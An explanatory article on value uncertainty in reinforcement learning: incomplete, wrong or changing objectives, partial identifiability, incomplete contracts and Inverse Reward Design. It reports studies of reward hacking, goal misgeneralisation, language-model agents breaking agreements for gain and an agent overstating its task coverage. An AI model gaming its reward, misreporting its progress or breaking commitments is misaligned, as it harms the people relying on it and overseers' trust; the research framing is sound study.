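# Value uncertainty in open-world agents: acting when the objective is incomplete or changes during learning

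## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about its objective

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act by trial and error. A designer writes a rule that scores what the system does, and the system adjusts its behaviour to get as high a score as it can. Most of the theory takes this rule as given. Under value uncertainty, the system is uncertain what it should pursue and has to act before anyone has settled the question. The problem is most pressing outside the laboratory, where a system meets situations its designer didn't foresee and works among people whose wishes change while it is in use.

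### The basic vocabulary

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that acts on an environment, receives an observation in return, and uses it to choose its next action. For a household robot, the *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands, what lies on the floor and which cupboards have room. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as picking up a sock. The *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action. This robot's designer has written one that gives +1 for each object put away and 0 for everything else. That is the *specified reward*, the one the agent has. The *true objective* is what the people in the house want, to whatever extent such a thing exists.

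The *return* is the total reward over time. Designers usually make later rewards count for a little less, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a robot that puts away one object in each of three steps earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. This technical use of the word has caused some confusion, discussed below.

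A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these pieces. It consists of a set of states, a probability for each possible starting state, a set of actions, a transition rule for the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, so once the robot is in the kitchen, the route it took there doesn't affect what happens next. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

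Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this list into the environment and the goal. The states, starting probabilities, actions and transition rule make up the environment and describe the physical world, while the reward function and discount factor make up the goal and define what it is to behave well. The distinction matters because an agent can learn about the environment in ways that it cannot learn about the goal.

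### A jigsaw on the floor

The robot has trained in rooms full of socks, cups and toys, and it tidies them well. One evening it finds a half-finished jigsaw on the living-room floor. None of its training rooms had one. If the jigsaw counts as a single object, the specified reward gives +1 for sweeping it into its box.

Suppose the robot does not take that number as final and considers two candidate objectives, which are reward functions that might each be the true one. They agree on every sock, cup and toy it has seen but differ on the jigsaw. One gives +1 for clearing it, and the other gives −10 because the owner has spent her week on it. Both give 0 for leaving it alone.

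Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a belief of this kind. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that candidate were true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. For example, the robot might start with probability 0.5 that the owner wants the jigsaw kept, then see her step carefully around it. If she would do this with probability 0.9 when she wants it kept and 0.3 when she does not, the robot's probability that she wants it kept rises to 0.75.

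More training of the same kind would not help, because both candidates make the same predictions about socks and cups. Each new tidy room multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and the rescaling cancels it. After ten thousand more rooms, the robot still assigns each candidate a probability of one half.

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case much like the jigsaw, in which a robot tidying a desk finds a carefully built Lego sports car. Kwon and colleagues collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 messy surfaces and had five people per object choose the most fitting way to tidy it from a list of options. A robot that could ask follow-up questions about each object and photograph it close up beat one working from a bare description of the scene by 27.7% on average, so plain facts about the object matter a good deal. But the people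 agreed with each other only 67% of the time. Kwon and colleagues suspected that some objects have no clear best answer, and that a robot would have to ask the particular owner. The same is true of the jigsaw. By looking closer, the robot can learn that the object is a jigsaw and about half done, but common sense doesn't settle what to do with it.

### Three things an agent can be unsure of

An agent can be uncertain about the world even when its objective is certain. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), an agent has to turn on a light at the end of a row of cells. It has skills for moving left and right and for working the switch, but it meets a door that its planning model does not contain, and it has to find out what the door does.

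An agent can also be unsure how much reward an action will bring. Much of the reinforcement learning literature calls this "value uncertainty", where "value" means expected return. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for a model's lack of knowledge about the long-term return of an action under a given policy. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and see how much their estimates disagree. The usage continues in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which uses estimates of this uncertainty to guide an agent's exploration.

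This second uncertainty can extend to the reward function itself, so it is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the objective. In *EUBRL* (2025), a method for Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent may not know where the rewards are or how large they are. It can find out by collecting more data, because a reward signal already exists and the agent observes it when it acts.

Uncertainty about what the reward *should* be is a different problem. The household robot may know for certain that clearing the jigsaw will add 1 to its score and still not know whether it should clear the jigsaw. Observing the score cannot settle this, because the robot is unsure whether the score measures the right thing. Hadfield-Menell states the difference formally. With unlimited data an agent can learn the environment, but it cannot learn the goal without further assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour.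 The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 above were such an assumption. If the owner steps carefully around everything because she has a bad knee, the robot learns nothing about the goal from watching her. Work on AI alignment, including *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), uses "value uncertainty" for this uncertainty about the objective, which is what the term means from here on.

Some systems try to measure both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the disagreement among several networks that estimate return and the spread among the scores that several people give the same action, then uses both to adjust the agent's confidence in that action. The method explicitly assumes that the uncertainty bounds the size of any error in the reward. The jigsaw could violate this assumption. If five annotators see a picture of scattered pieces, all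 five may score clearing them +1, since none of them knows about the owner's week. The spread would then be zero even though the reward is wrong.

An agent with two candidate objectives could average them, weighted by how likely each is, and act on the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts that uncertainty about the objective then makes no difference to what the agent does, but only if no further evidence about the owner's wishes can ever arrive. If a robot is 95% sure that the jigsaw is clutter, the average score for clearing it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. This is better than the 0 for leaving it, so the robot clears it. Without further evidence, a second robot that is *certain* clearing is worth 0.45 will behave in exactly the same way.

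Uncertainty about the objective does make a difference when the robot can still get evidence. Suppose it can ask the owner, who answers truthfully, but interrupting her lowers its score by 0.1. It then clears the jigsaw in the 95% of cases where she does not mind and leaves it in the rest, for an expected score of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, nearly twice the 0.45 it expects without asking. A robot that treats 0.45 as the certain value of clearing the jigsaw has no reason to ask. The practical case for keeping the objective uncertain therefore depends on having someone to ask or observe.

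### How an objective fails in an open world

Much of machine learning has worked under what *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes as the closed-world assumption, that the designer knows every possible category and data distribution beforehand and that these stay fixed. An *open world* can contain situations, objects or considerations absent from the designer's description. Researchers have mostly defined openness in terms of facts about the world. For example, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the SAIL-ON research programme sought to define a novel situation as one that violates assumptions in the agent's model of the external world, including other agents.

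More recent work on AI agents also considers uncertainty about what the task requires. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls a task open if the conditions for valid action are still underspecified when the agent acts. For instance, an instruction to notify the customer may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. *Forage V2* (2026) defines an open-world task as one where nobody has fixed in advance what counts as finished, so the agent must work this out during the task. In earlier experiments with the same system on collections of documents, a single agent judged this badly, reporting complete coverage when it had found 15.9% of the items.

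One kind of openness can occur without the other. An unfamiliar brand of mug and the jigsaw are both new to the robot, but only the jigsaw raises a new question about what the owner wants. The mug goes in the cupboard with the other mugs.

In an open world the specified reward can fail in three ways.

The reward function can be *wrong*, meaning that it covers a case but rewards the wrong action. Suppose the training rooms contained wet towels, and the robot earned +1 for each one it folded into the wardrobe, when the owner wanted them hung up.

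The objective can be *silent* about a case, as it is about the jigsaw, because the designer never considered it. The gap is hard to see because a reward function written as code returns a number for any input. Here, a rule about "objects" returns +1 only because of how it happens to be worded. In a similar example from Hadfield-Menell, a coffee-making robot works from its owner's ranking of drinks. It discovers black-market bean producers whose methods damage the environment, and it buys from them because nothing in its objective penalises illegality or environmental damage. Such gaps are common. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) points out that real tasks often depend on constraints that nobody states.

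The objective can also be *changing*. When the robot arrives in March, the owner thinks a tidy room is one with everything out of sight. By June she finds such rooms bleak and prefers to have the things she is using left within reach. The March reward was correct at the time, but it no longer matches what she wants.

Designers of household robots can avoid much of this by supplying the answers beforehand. In the room-tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a "household memory" specifies where each belonging goes and how to sort the waste. The robot is therefore given its objective, and the difficulty lies in perception and handling. A desk-clearing robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) comes closer to the jigsaw. It waits until nobody is at the desk, finds several objects, and concludes that its rules identify only an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish. It throws the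 bottle away and leaves the rest. Leaving objects alone when no rule covers them is a sensible default on a desk, where it does little harm, but a poor one for a robot that finds a pan smoking on the stove and has no rule about pans.

### Where the idea came from

Daniel Dewey gave an early formal statement of the idea in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to build machines far more intelligent than people, because a reinforcement learning agent aims to maximise its expected reward and will often work against humans, who have other goals. He instead defined *value learners*, agents that can learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start, provided the designer tells them what counts as evidence about it. The utility function here plays the role of the true objective. The designer of the household robot, for example,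 must specify that the owner's remarks or careful steps are evidence about whether jigsaws matter, but she need not know the answer herself.

This shifts the designer's difficulty to specifying what counts as evidence about values, since a value learner with a bad account of evidence will learn the wrong thing with great confidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines a further complication. An agent that learns its values already has some values while it is learning, and these may give it preferences about how the learning turns out, which an agent learning facts about cupboards does not have.

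Russell brought the idea to a wider audience, mainly through his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He observes that in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a system knows the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but mostly kept assuming that it knows the objective. He finds this hard to explain because they worked on problems such as recommending medical treatment, where the system cannot know at the outset what the patient, the relatives and the insurers prefer. His proposal has three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The formal version is the assistance game, a model in which a person and an agent share one reward that only the person knows. Russell lists changing preferences as an open problem, and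 Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object that existing assistance games assume fixed preferences defined in advance.

Researchers who accept that the objective is uncertain hold five views on what the agent should do. The first, closest to Russell's, is that the owner knows what she wants and the agent should infer it from what she says and does. The second is that the agent should keep considering all its candidate objectives and prefer actions with tolerable results under every one. Researchers who hold the third view doubt that the true objective is among those candidates, and want an agent that can discover new things that matter, such as that unfinished work can deserve protection. The fourth view is that the agent must keep revising its estimate of the objective as the owner's wishes change. The fifth is that when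 the owner wants different things in March and June, no amount of evidence can show which wishes the agent should serve, so someone has to choose.

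## How an incomplete or changing objective differs from a wrong one

In the examples of the wet towels, the jigsaw and the owner's change of mind, the robot does something its owner doesn't want. But the problems need different fixes, and a robot that mistakes one for another can make things worse.

### Three definitions

R̂ is the specified reward, and R* is the true objective. D is the set of choices that the designer's specification or the evidence the agent has gathered covers, such as what to do with a wet towel.

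The reward is *misspecified* if R̂ and R* rank some pair of options in D differently, as they do with folding and hanging the towel. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly calls a stand-in reward, or proxy, misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering. Some errors of this kind do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a system learning in small steps can stall on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time, and that wrongly scoring a mediocre answer as low as the worst ones can end the stall.

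An objective is *incomplete* if two reward functions can agree with everything anyone has specified or observed about D but rank some options outside D differently, as the two candidates for the jigsaw do. R̂ might be right about the jigsaw, but the agent has no grounds for thinking so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer in this position. In that model, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment the agent will meet, given the true reward.

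A *changing* objective has a time index, R*ₜ, and its ranking of outcomes changes over time. The owner's ranking of tidy rooms, for example, changed between March and June. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a fuller formal model, in which the agent's actions can also change the reward.

### Four tests

| | Wrong | Incomplete | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
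| What does a perfect optimiser do? | Folds every wet towel into the wardrobe | Tidies the socks correctly and clears the jigsaw by accident of wording | Clears the table in June because she wanted that in March |
| Does more data of the same kind help? | Only if it shows what she wants done with towels | No | Old data hurts, fresh data helps |
| Could the agent notice? | Only from evidence other than its score | Yes, in advance, if it can describe what is missing | Late, and with some doubt |
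| What repair is possible? | Correct the entry | Get new evidence or adopt a default | Keep updating, and decide which version counts |

If an agent's reward function is wrong, training on more data scored by that function won't reveal the error, but watching how people respond to its work can. Suppose a robot is rewarded for folding towels and putting them in the wardrobe, even when they are wet. Training on ten thousand more towels with the same reward function will only make it better at folding wet towels. If it sees the owner take them out and hang them up, it has evidence that the function is wrong.

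When an objective changes, a large amount of old evidence makes an agent slow to adjust. Suppose the robot has watched the owner put her things out of sight on 90 days, and then leave them within reach on 10 days in June. If it counts all 100 days equally, it estimates a 90% chance that she wants them out of sight. If she leaves them within reach for ten more days, the estimate falls only to 82%, even though she has now done so for 20 days in a row.

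An incomplete objective is the easiest of the three to detect before anything goes wrong. The robot can compare its candidate objectives, find that they agree about cups but disagree about jigsaws, and stop before acting. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) works with rewards of the form w·φ(s), where φ lists measurable features of a situation and w gives the weight of each. If a feature never varied while a person was teaching the robot, the lessons contain no information about its weight. Earlier work had found that robots can detect underspecified features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, and *Asking Smarter Questions* uses those detections to direct the robot's questions to the person. This works only if φ includes the feature. A robot whose φ counts objects but has no entry for unfinished work cannot represent the candidate that protects the jigsaw.

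A change in the objective is harder to spot. When the owner first leaves a book on the table in June, the robot can't tell from that one book whether she has changed her mind, she was in a hurry, or it has misread her since March.

### Why several rewards fit the same evidence

Longer observation does not always close the gaps in an agent's knowledge of its objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. It treats each source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward into data. A learner that sees f(R*), the data from the true reward R*, cannot distinguish R* from any other reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The reward is therefore only *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data narrow it down to a group of rewards but no further.

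*Potential shaping* produces one such group. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, entering the kitchen adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving at the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole run, the discounted additions always sum to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. A person would therefore behave the same way under either reward, so watching them could not reveal which one they were acting on.

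Econometricians met the same obstacle when inferring people's preferences from their choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the results back to 1993. In its model, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their long-run values, so choices reveal that difference but not what either action is worth by itself. If the owner leaves the jigsaw alone four times as often as she clears it, leaving it is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than clearing it.

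Some evidence rules out more possible objectives than other evidence. Perfectly optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. If a person makes mistakes, and makes serious ones less often, their behaviour also shows something about how much better the best actions are. Skalse and colleagues found the same when people pick the better of two short stretches of behaviour. If their mistakes follow a particular known pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in that environment. Error-free comparisons determine less, because they show only which stretch is better.

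Often the leftover ambiguity is harmless. If every reward in the group recommends the same behaviour, the agent can use any of them. The trouble starts when the environment changes. Suppose a robot carrying a tray across the training house delivers it nine times in ten and drops it once. Three candidate rewards fit equally well:

| | Delivered | Dropped | Average in training (10% dropped) | Average on a slippery floor (50% dropped) |
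|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | +1 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate C | −1 | +9 | 0 | +4 |

In the training house, carrying the tray is worth 0 on average under all three, so they lead to the same behaviour. On the slippery floor, the agent should carry it under C but not under A. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can assign that action any average value. The theorem covers evidence derived from the long-run values of actions, including observed behaviour, and requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

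Asking the owner to compare a delivered tray with a dropped one would distinguish between the candidates. But even the most informative source cannot determine the reward of anything that cannot happen in the training environment, and in an open world some of those things happen later. These results are also a best case, since they assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the person behaves, and the owner's bad knee would make that model wrong.

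### The comparison with contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but nobody can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot imagine every contingency, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more. Most of these reasons apply equally to reward functions, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard flawed rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

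Contracts work even when they are incomplete, and "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" explains why with an example from earlier safety research. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Courts, customs and conscience add *implied terms* to her written contract, but the robot's reward function has only its written terms.

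A longer list of rules would not supply that background. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot must be able to predict what the community around it would condemn, which is a different skill from learning one owner's preferences.

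That seemed remote in 2018, but language models have since made part of it practical. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract comparison to them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, recommends using such models to fill gaps in contracts written by people, arguing that these contracts are redundant enough for a reader to reconstruct what is missing. However, working out an implied term is easier than keeping to it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents built on language models left out contingencies that they could have written into their agreements, and broke the agreements when doing so benefited them. An agent may now know that it should walk around the vase, but someone still has to make that knowledge affect what it pursues.

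### What happens to whatever the reward omits

A reward that omits the jigsaw can still lead the robot to treat it badly. Economists have long known that such omissions can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite teachers, who spend less time on creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores, so a fixed salary may serve the school better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better for her. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited shared capacity. The robot's reward includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as it can. Each attribute has a minimum value.

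If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could score better by lowering it slightly to raise an attribute in the reward. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum might be quite acceptable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete objective is disastrous. Under this condition, for every choice of J attributes and any level of true utility, however low, optimisation will push true utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for each level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or somewhere bad. They prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.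 Diminishing returns are the usual reason it holds.

In a small example, three goods share a budget of 12, and true utility is the sum of their natural logarithms. The specified reward includes only the first two goods.

| Amounts of the three goods | Specified reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The robot raises both the specified reward and true utility between the first row and the second, so an owner who checked then would be pleased. Between the second row and the third, the specified reward rises by another 0.81 while true utility falls by 5.18. (The condition holds if each attribute is the logarithm of a good. None can exceed ln 12, so none can fall very far if the total is to stay above some level.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility also rises and then falls in a model of a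 recommender system that balances advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. It eventually drops below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the reward includes.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the floor. If something else kept the third good at 3 or more, true utility would fall only from 4.16 to 4.11. If the owner cared about the plain sum of the goods, the omission would not reduce her utility, because the total stays at 12. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the optimiser works, so a weak or slow one may never get past the second row.

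Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, and then a combination. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably written reward is a true gain. This is safe, but it can leave the robot with nothing to improve. That happens when it starts from 2, 2, 8 with the third good frozen, although a utility of 4.16 was within reach. The robot also needs a list of the attributes to freeze, and the designer left them out partly because she couldn't list them.

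Alternatively, the owner could check in at regular intervals and rewrite the reward or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot that destroys a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another does damage before the first check, so she does best to switch it off at once. Regular checks work better if the robot never wastes anything and changes little between checks. She can then reward the attributes where a small increase currently matters most to her, relative to what it uses up, and update the list as that ranking changes. In the example, she would start by rewarding the first two goods and stop the robot at 4, 4, 4, where a small increase in any of the three matters equally. She could also combine the remedies by rewarding only the most and least pressing attributes at each step and freezing the rest, which leads to the best possible state under some further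 assumptions about the shape of the problem. All of these methods require the owner to know the current level of every attribute.

Giving the robot a narrower objective does not avoid the problem either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It shows that a reward narrowed by dropping terms usually fails this test. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result, when the agent can choose from a broad enough range of policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones equivalent to the true reward. If the set of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition, so limiting what the agent can do provides some safety that rewording the reward can't.

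### When the reward was right and the agent learned something else

Suppose the designer had thought of jigsaws and set a reward of −10 for clearing one, but no training room contained a jigsaw. The robot might still sweep one into the box. Its reward was correct and covered the case, but in training "clear everything off the floor" had earned just as much as the intended goal, and the robot learned that instead.

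This is *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system acting, in a new setting, in a way that fits some other goal rather than the intended one, even though it is capable of achieving the intended goal there. In the formal definition in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent acts everywhere as if it were maximising some reward R′, but this coincides with maximising the true reward R only in training.

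In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin, worth 10 points, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Another agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

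The designer can address this problem by changing the training, because the reward is already correct. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the first agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that selecting training situations adversarially also helps. Letting the agent see its score as it acts may not be enough. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe each penalty it received.

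Goal misgeneralisation can also resemble a changing objective. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly as they became scarce. Early on, chopping faster was always better. Once the agent was good at it, it usually felled every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. The reward function stayed the same throughout, but the agent had become skilled enough that chopping as fast as it could was no longer the best strategy.

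Researchers disagree about how much such experiments show about goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that researchers cannot yet show conclusively that a system has learned a different goal, and that in realistic settings a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. The definition from Shah and colleagues avoids the first difficulty because it requires only that the system's behaviour fit a goal, not that the system contain one.

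### Where the categories blur

In a reward of the form w·φ(s), leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The three-goods reward can therefore be described as a complete reward with one wrong weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield classify incompleteness as "misspecification". *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) does the same, sorting proxies into those that give the right considerations the wrong weights, those that measure a concept by the wrong quantities, and those that measure over too narrow a domain, such as a traffic reward that monitors speed only near a merge. The last group could equally be called incomplete.

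An optimiser given only the final reward function cannot distinguish a reward of zero that the designer chose from one she never considered. The distinction becomes useful when the agent also knows how the designer came to write the function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the settings she had in mind, and tests this approach on a robot that encounters lava the designer had not anticipated.

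A changing objective can similarly be redescribed as an incomplete one. If we add the date to the state, the owner's wishes become a single fixed function of situation and date. Evidence from March doesn't determine what the owner will want in June, but the agent can learn this from new evidence. However, some actions in March, such as giving away the bookshelf, have effects that last until June, and these actions score differently under the owner's March and June wishes. Adding the date does not settle which score the agent should use.

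## The view that the agent should infer a hidden objective

Russell, Hadfield-Menell, the roboticist Anca Dragan and their colleagues at Berkeley hold that the robot's owner has a true objective and knows it, at least implicitly, even if she could never write it all down. Everything she says and does, including reaching for the off switch, is then evidence about that objective.

The robot needs only one fixed aim, to maximise its owner's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with the economic problem of how an employer should set incentives for an employee. The employee's own desires may conflict with the employer's, but a robot has no desires of its own, so any misalignment comes entirely from the person knowing something the robot doesn't. They would rather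 build a machine that provably arrives at the right purpose as it works than give it a purpose at the start.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers rewards from behaviour. It assumes that a person acts optimally, or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would make her actions the best ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in using it alone. First, a robot that watches someone have coffee every morning could learn that coffee is rewarding and start trying to get coffee for itself. Defining the robot's objective as the person's reward solves this. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

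### Reading a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is a human action too, so the robot can treat the function as evidence of what its designer wants. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass, but she doesn't think of lava. When the robot encounters lava, its perception system produces a meaningless classification, which makes the reward arbitrary. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive into the lava.

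The method assumes only that the more a reward produces truly good behaviour in the training environment, the more likely a designer is to write it. It assumes nothing about how the reward performs elsewhere. People interpret speech in a similar way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Suppose rewards have the form w·φ(ξ), where ξ is a whole run and φ(ξ) adds up its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let ŵ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the true weights and M the training environment. A robot that follows ŵ in M produces certain feature totals on average. Call them φ̂. The probability that Alice would write ŵ is then

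P(ŵ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̂)

The number β measures her skill as a designer. At β = 0 she picks rewards at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks one that works well in training. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the probability of each candidate w:

P(w | ŵ, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̂) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written, each with its own feature totals.

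Suppose the designer could have written only two rewards. One penalises grass and sends the robot round the lawn, and the other ignores grass and sends it across. She wrote the first. If she minds about the grass, going round is worth 2 to her and going across 0. If she doesn't, going round is worth 1 and going across 2. With β = 1, she would write the first reward with probability e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 if she minds and e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27 if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds now believes with probability 0.77 that she minds.

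Next, divide each candidate into two versions, one where lava is harmless and one where it is disastrous. M contains no lava, so w·φ̂ and every term in Z(w) are the same for both versions. The robot has learned about grass from Alice's reward, but its probability that lava is disastrous has not changed, just as its belief about the jigsaw did not change after ten thousand tidy rooms.

Dividing by Z(w) corrects for candidates that assign high worth to every route. Without this division, a candidate that added 10 to the worth of every route would seem about 22,000 times more likely, even though adding 10 does not help explain why Alice chose the reward she did. Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave under another reward, and there may be infinitely many rewards.

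*Inverse Reward Design* tries two approximations. The first draws a limited number of possible rewards at random, works out the behaviour that each produces, and sums over those alone, together with the behaviour that is best under w itself. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this extra term helps because it is the largest the sum could contain, and the largest of several exponentials is often close to their total. The second approximation replaces the possible rewards with all possible runs:

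Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

A robot using inverse reinforcement learning would make this same calculation after watching β demonstrations with feature totals φ̂. The more the agent trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it treats her one reward as equivalent to.

To plan with these probabilities, the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* draws a sample of candidates and chooses the route that does best under whichever candidate is worst for it. Averaging over the candidates would discard the uncertainty. The robot can pick the worst candidate once for the whole route or separately for each step. In a preliminary comparison, picking it separately kept the robot out of lava much more reliably, probably because the whole-route version needs a single candidate in the sample that gets every type of terrain right.

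Comparing worst cases also requires the candidate objectives to share a zero point. Training shows only which routes are better than others, so one candidate may arbitrarily score every route 5 points lower than another does, and the robot would then treat that candidate as the worst case for every route. Scoring the robot's average training behaviour as zero under every candidate worked best of three possible reference points.

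### Lavaland

The experiments take place on a grid map called Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiments measure the fraction of runs in which the robot enters a lava cell.

In the two simpler versions, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain. One version adds lava, whose weight in the reward was never tested in training. The other gives the robot two sensors that always agree in training, then adds lava that looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Alice's reward would have worked equally well in training with either sensor, so a robot that considers where that reward came from heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

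The two harder versions have no feature for lava. The robot sees each cell as 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fits a reward function directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 sampled cells. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attaches the rewards to its output.

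A chart in *Inverse Reward Design* shows that, in both simpler versions, the robot that used the method entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. It also did so when the reward was fitted to the raw numbers, even though nothing in its input was labelled as lava. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which had to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and so probably labelled at least one as a target on many maps.

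Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything new, even an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is reasonably close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants. Alice was also simulated, and her errors were simple and unbiased.

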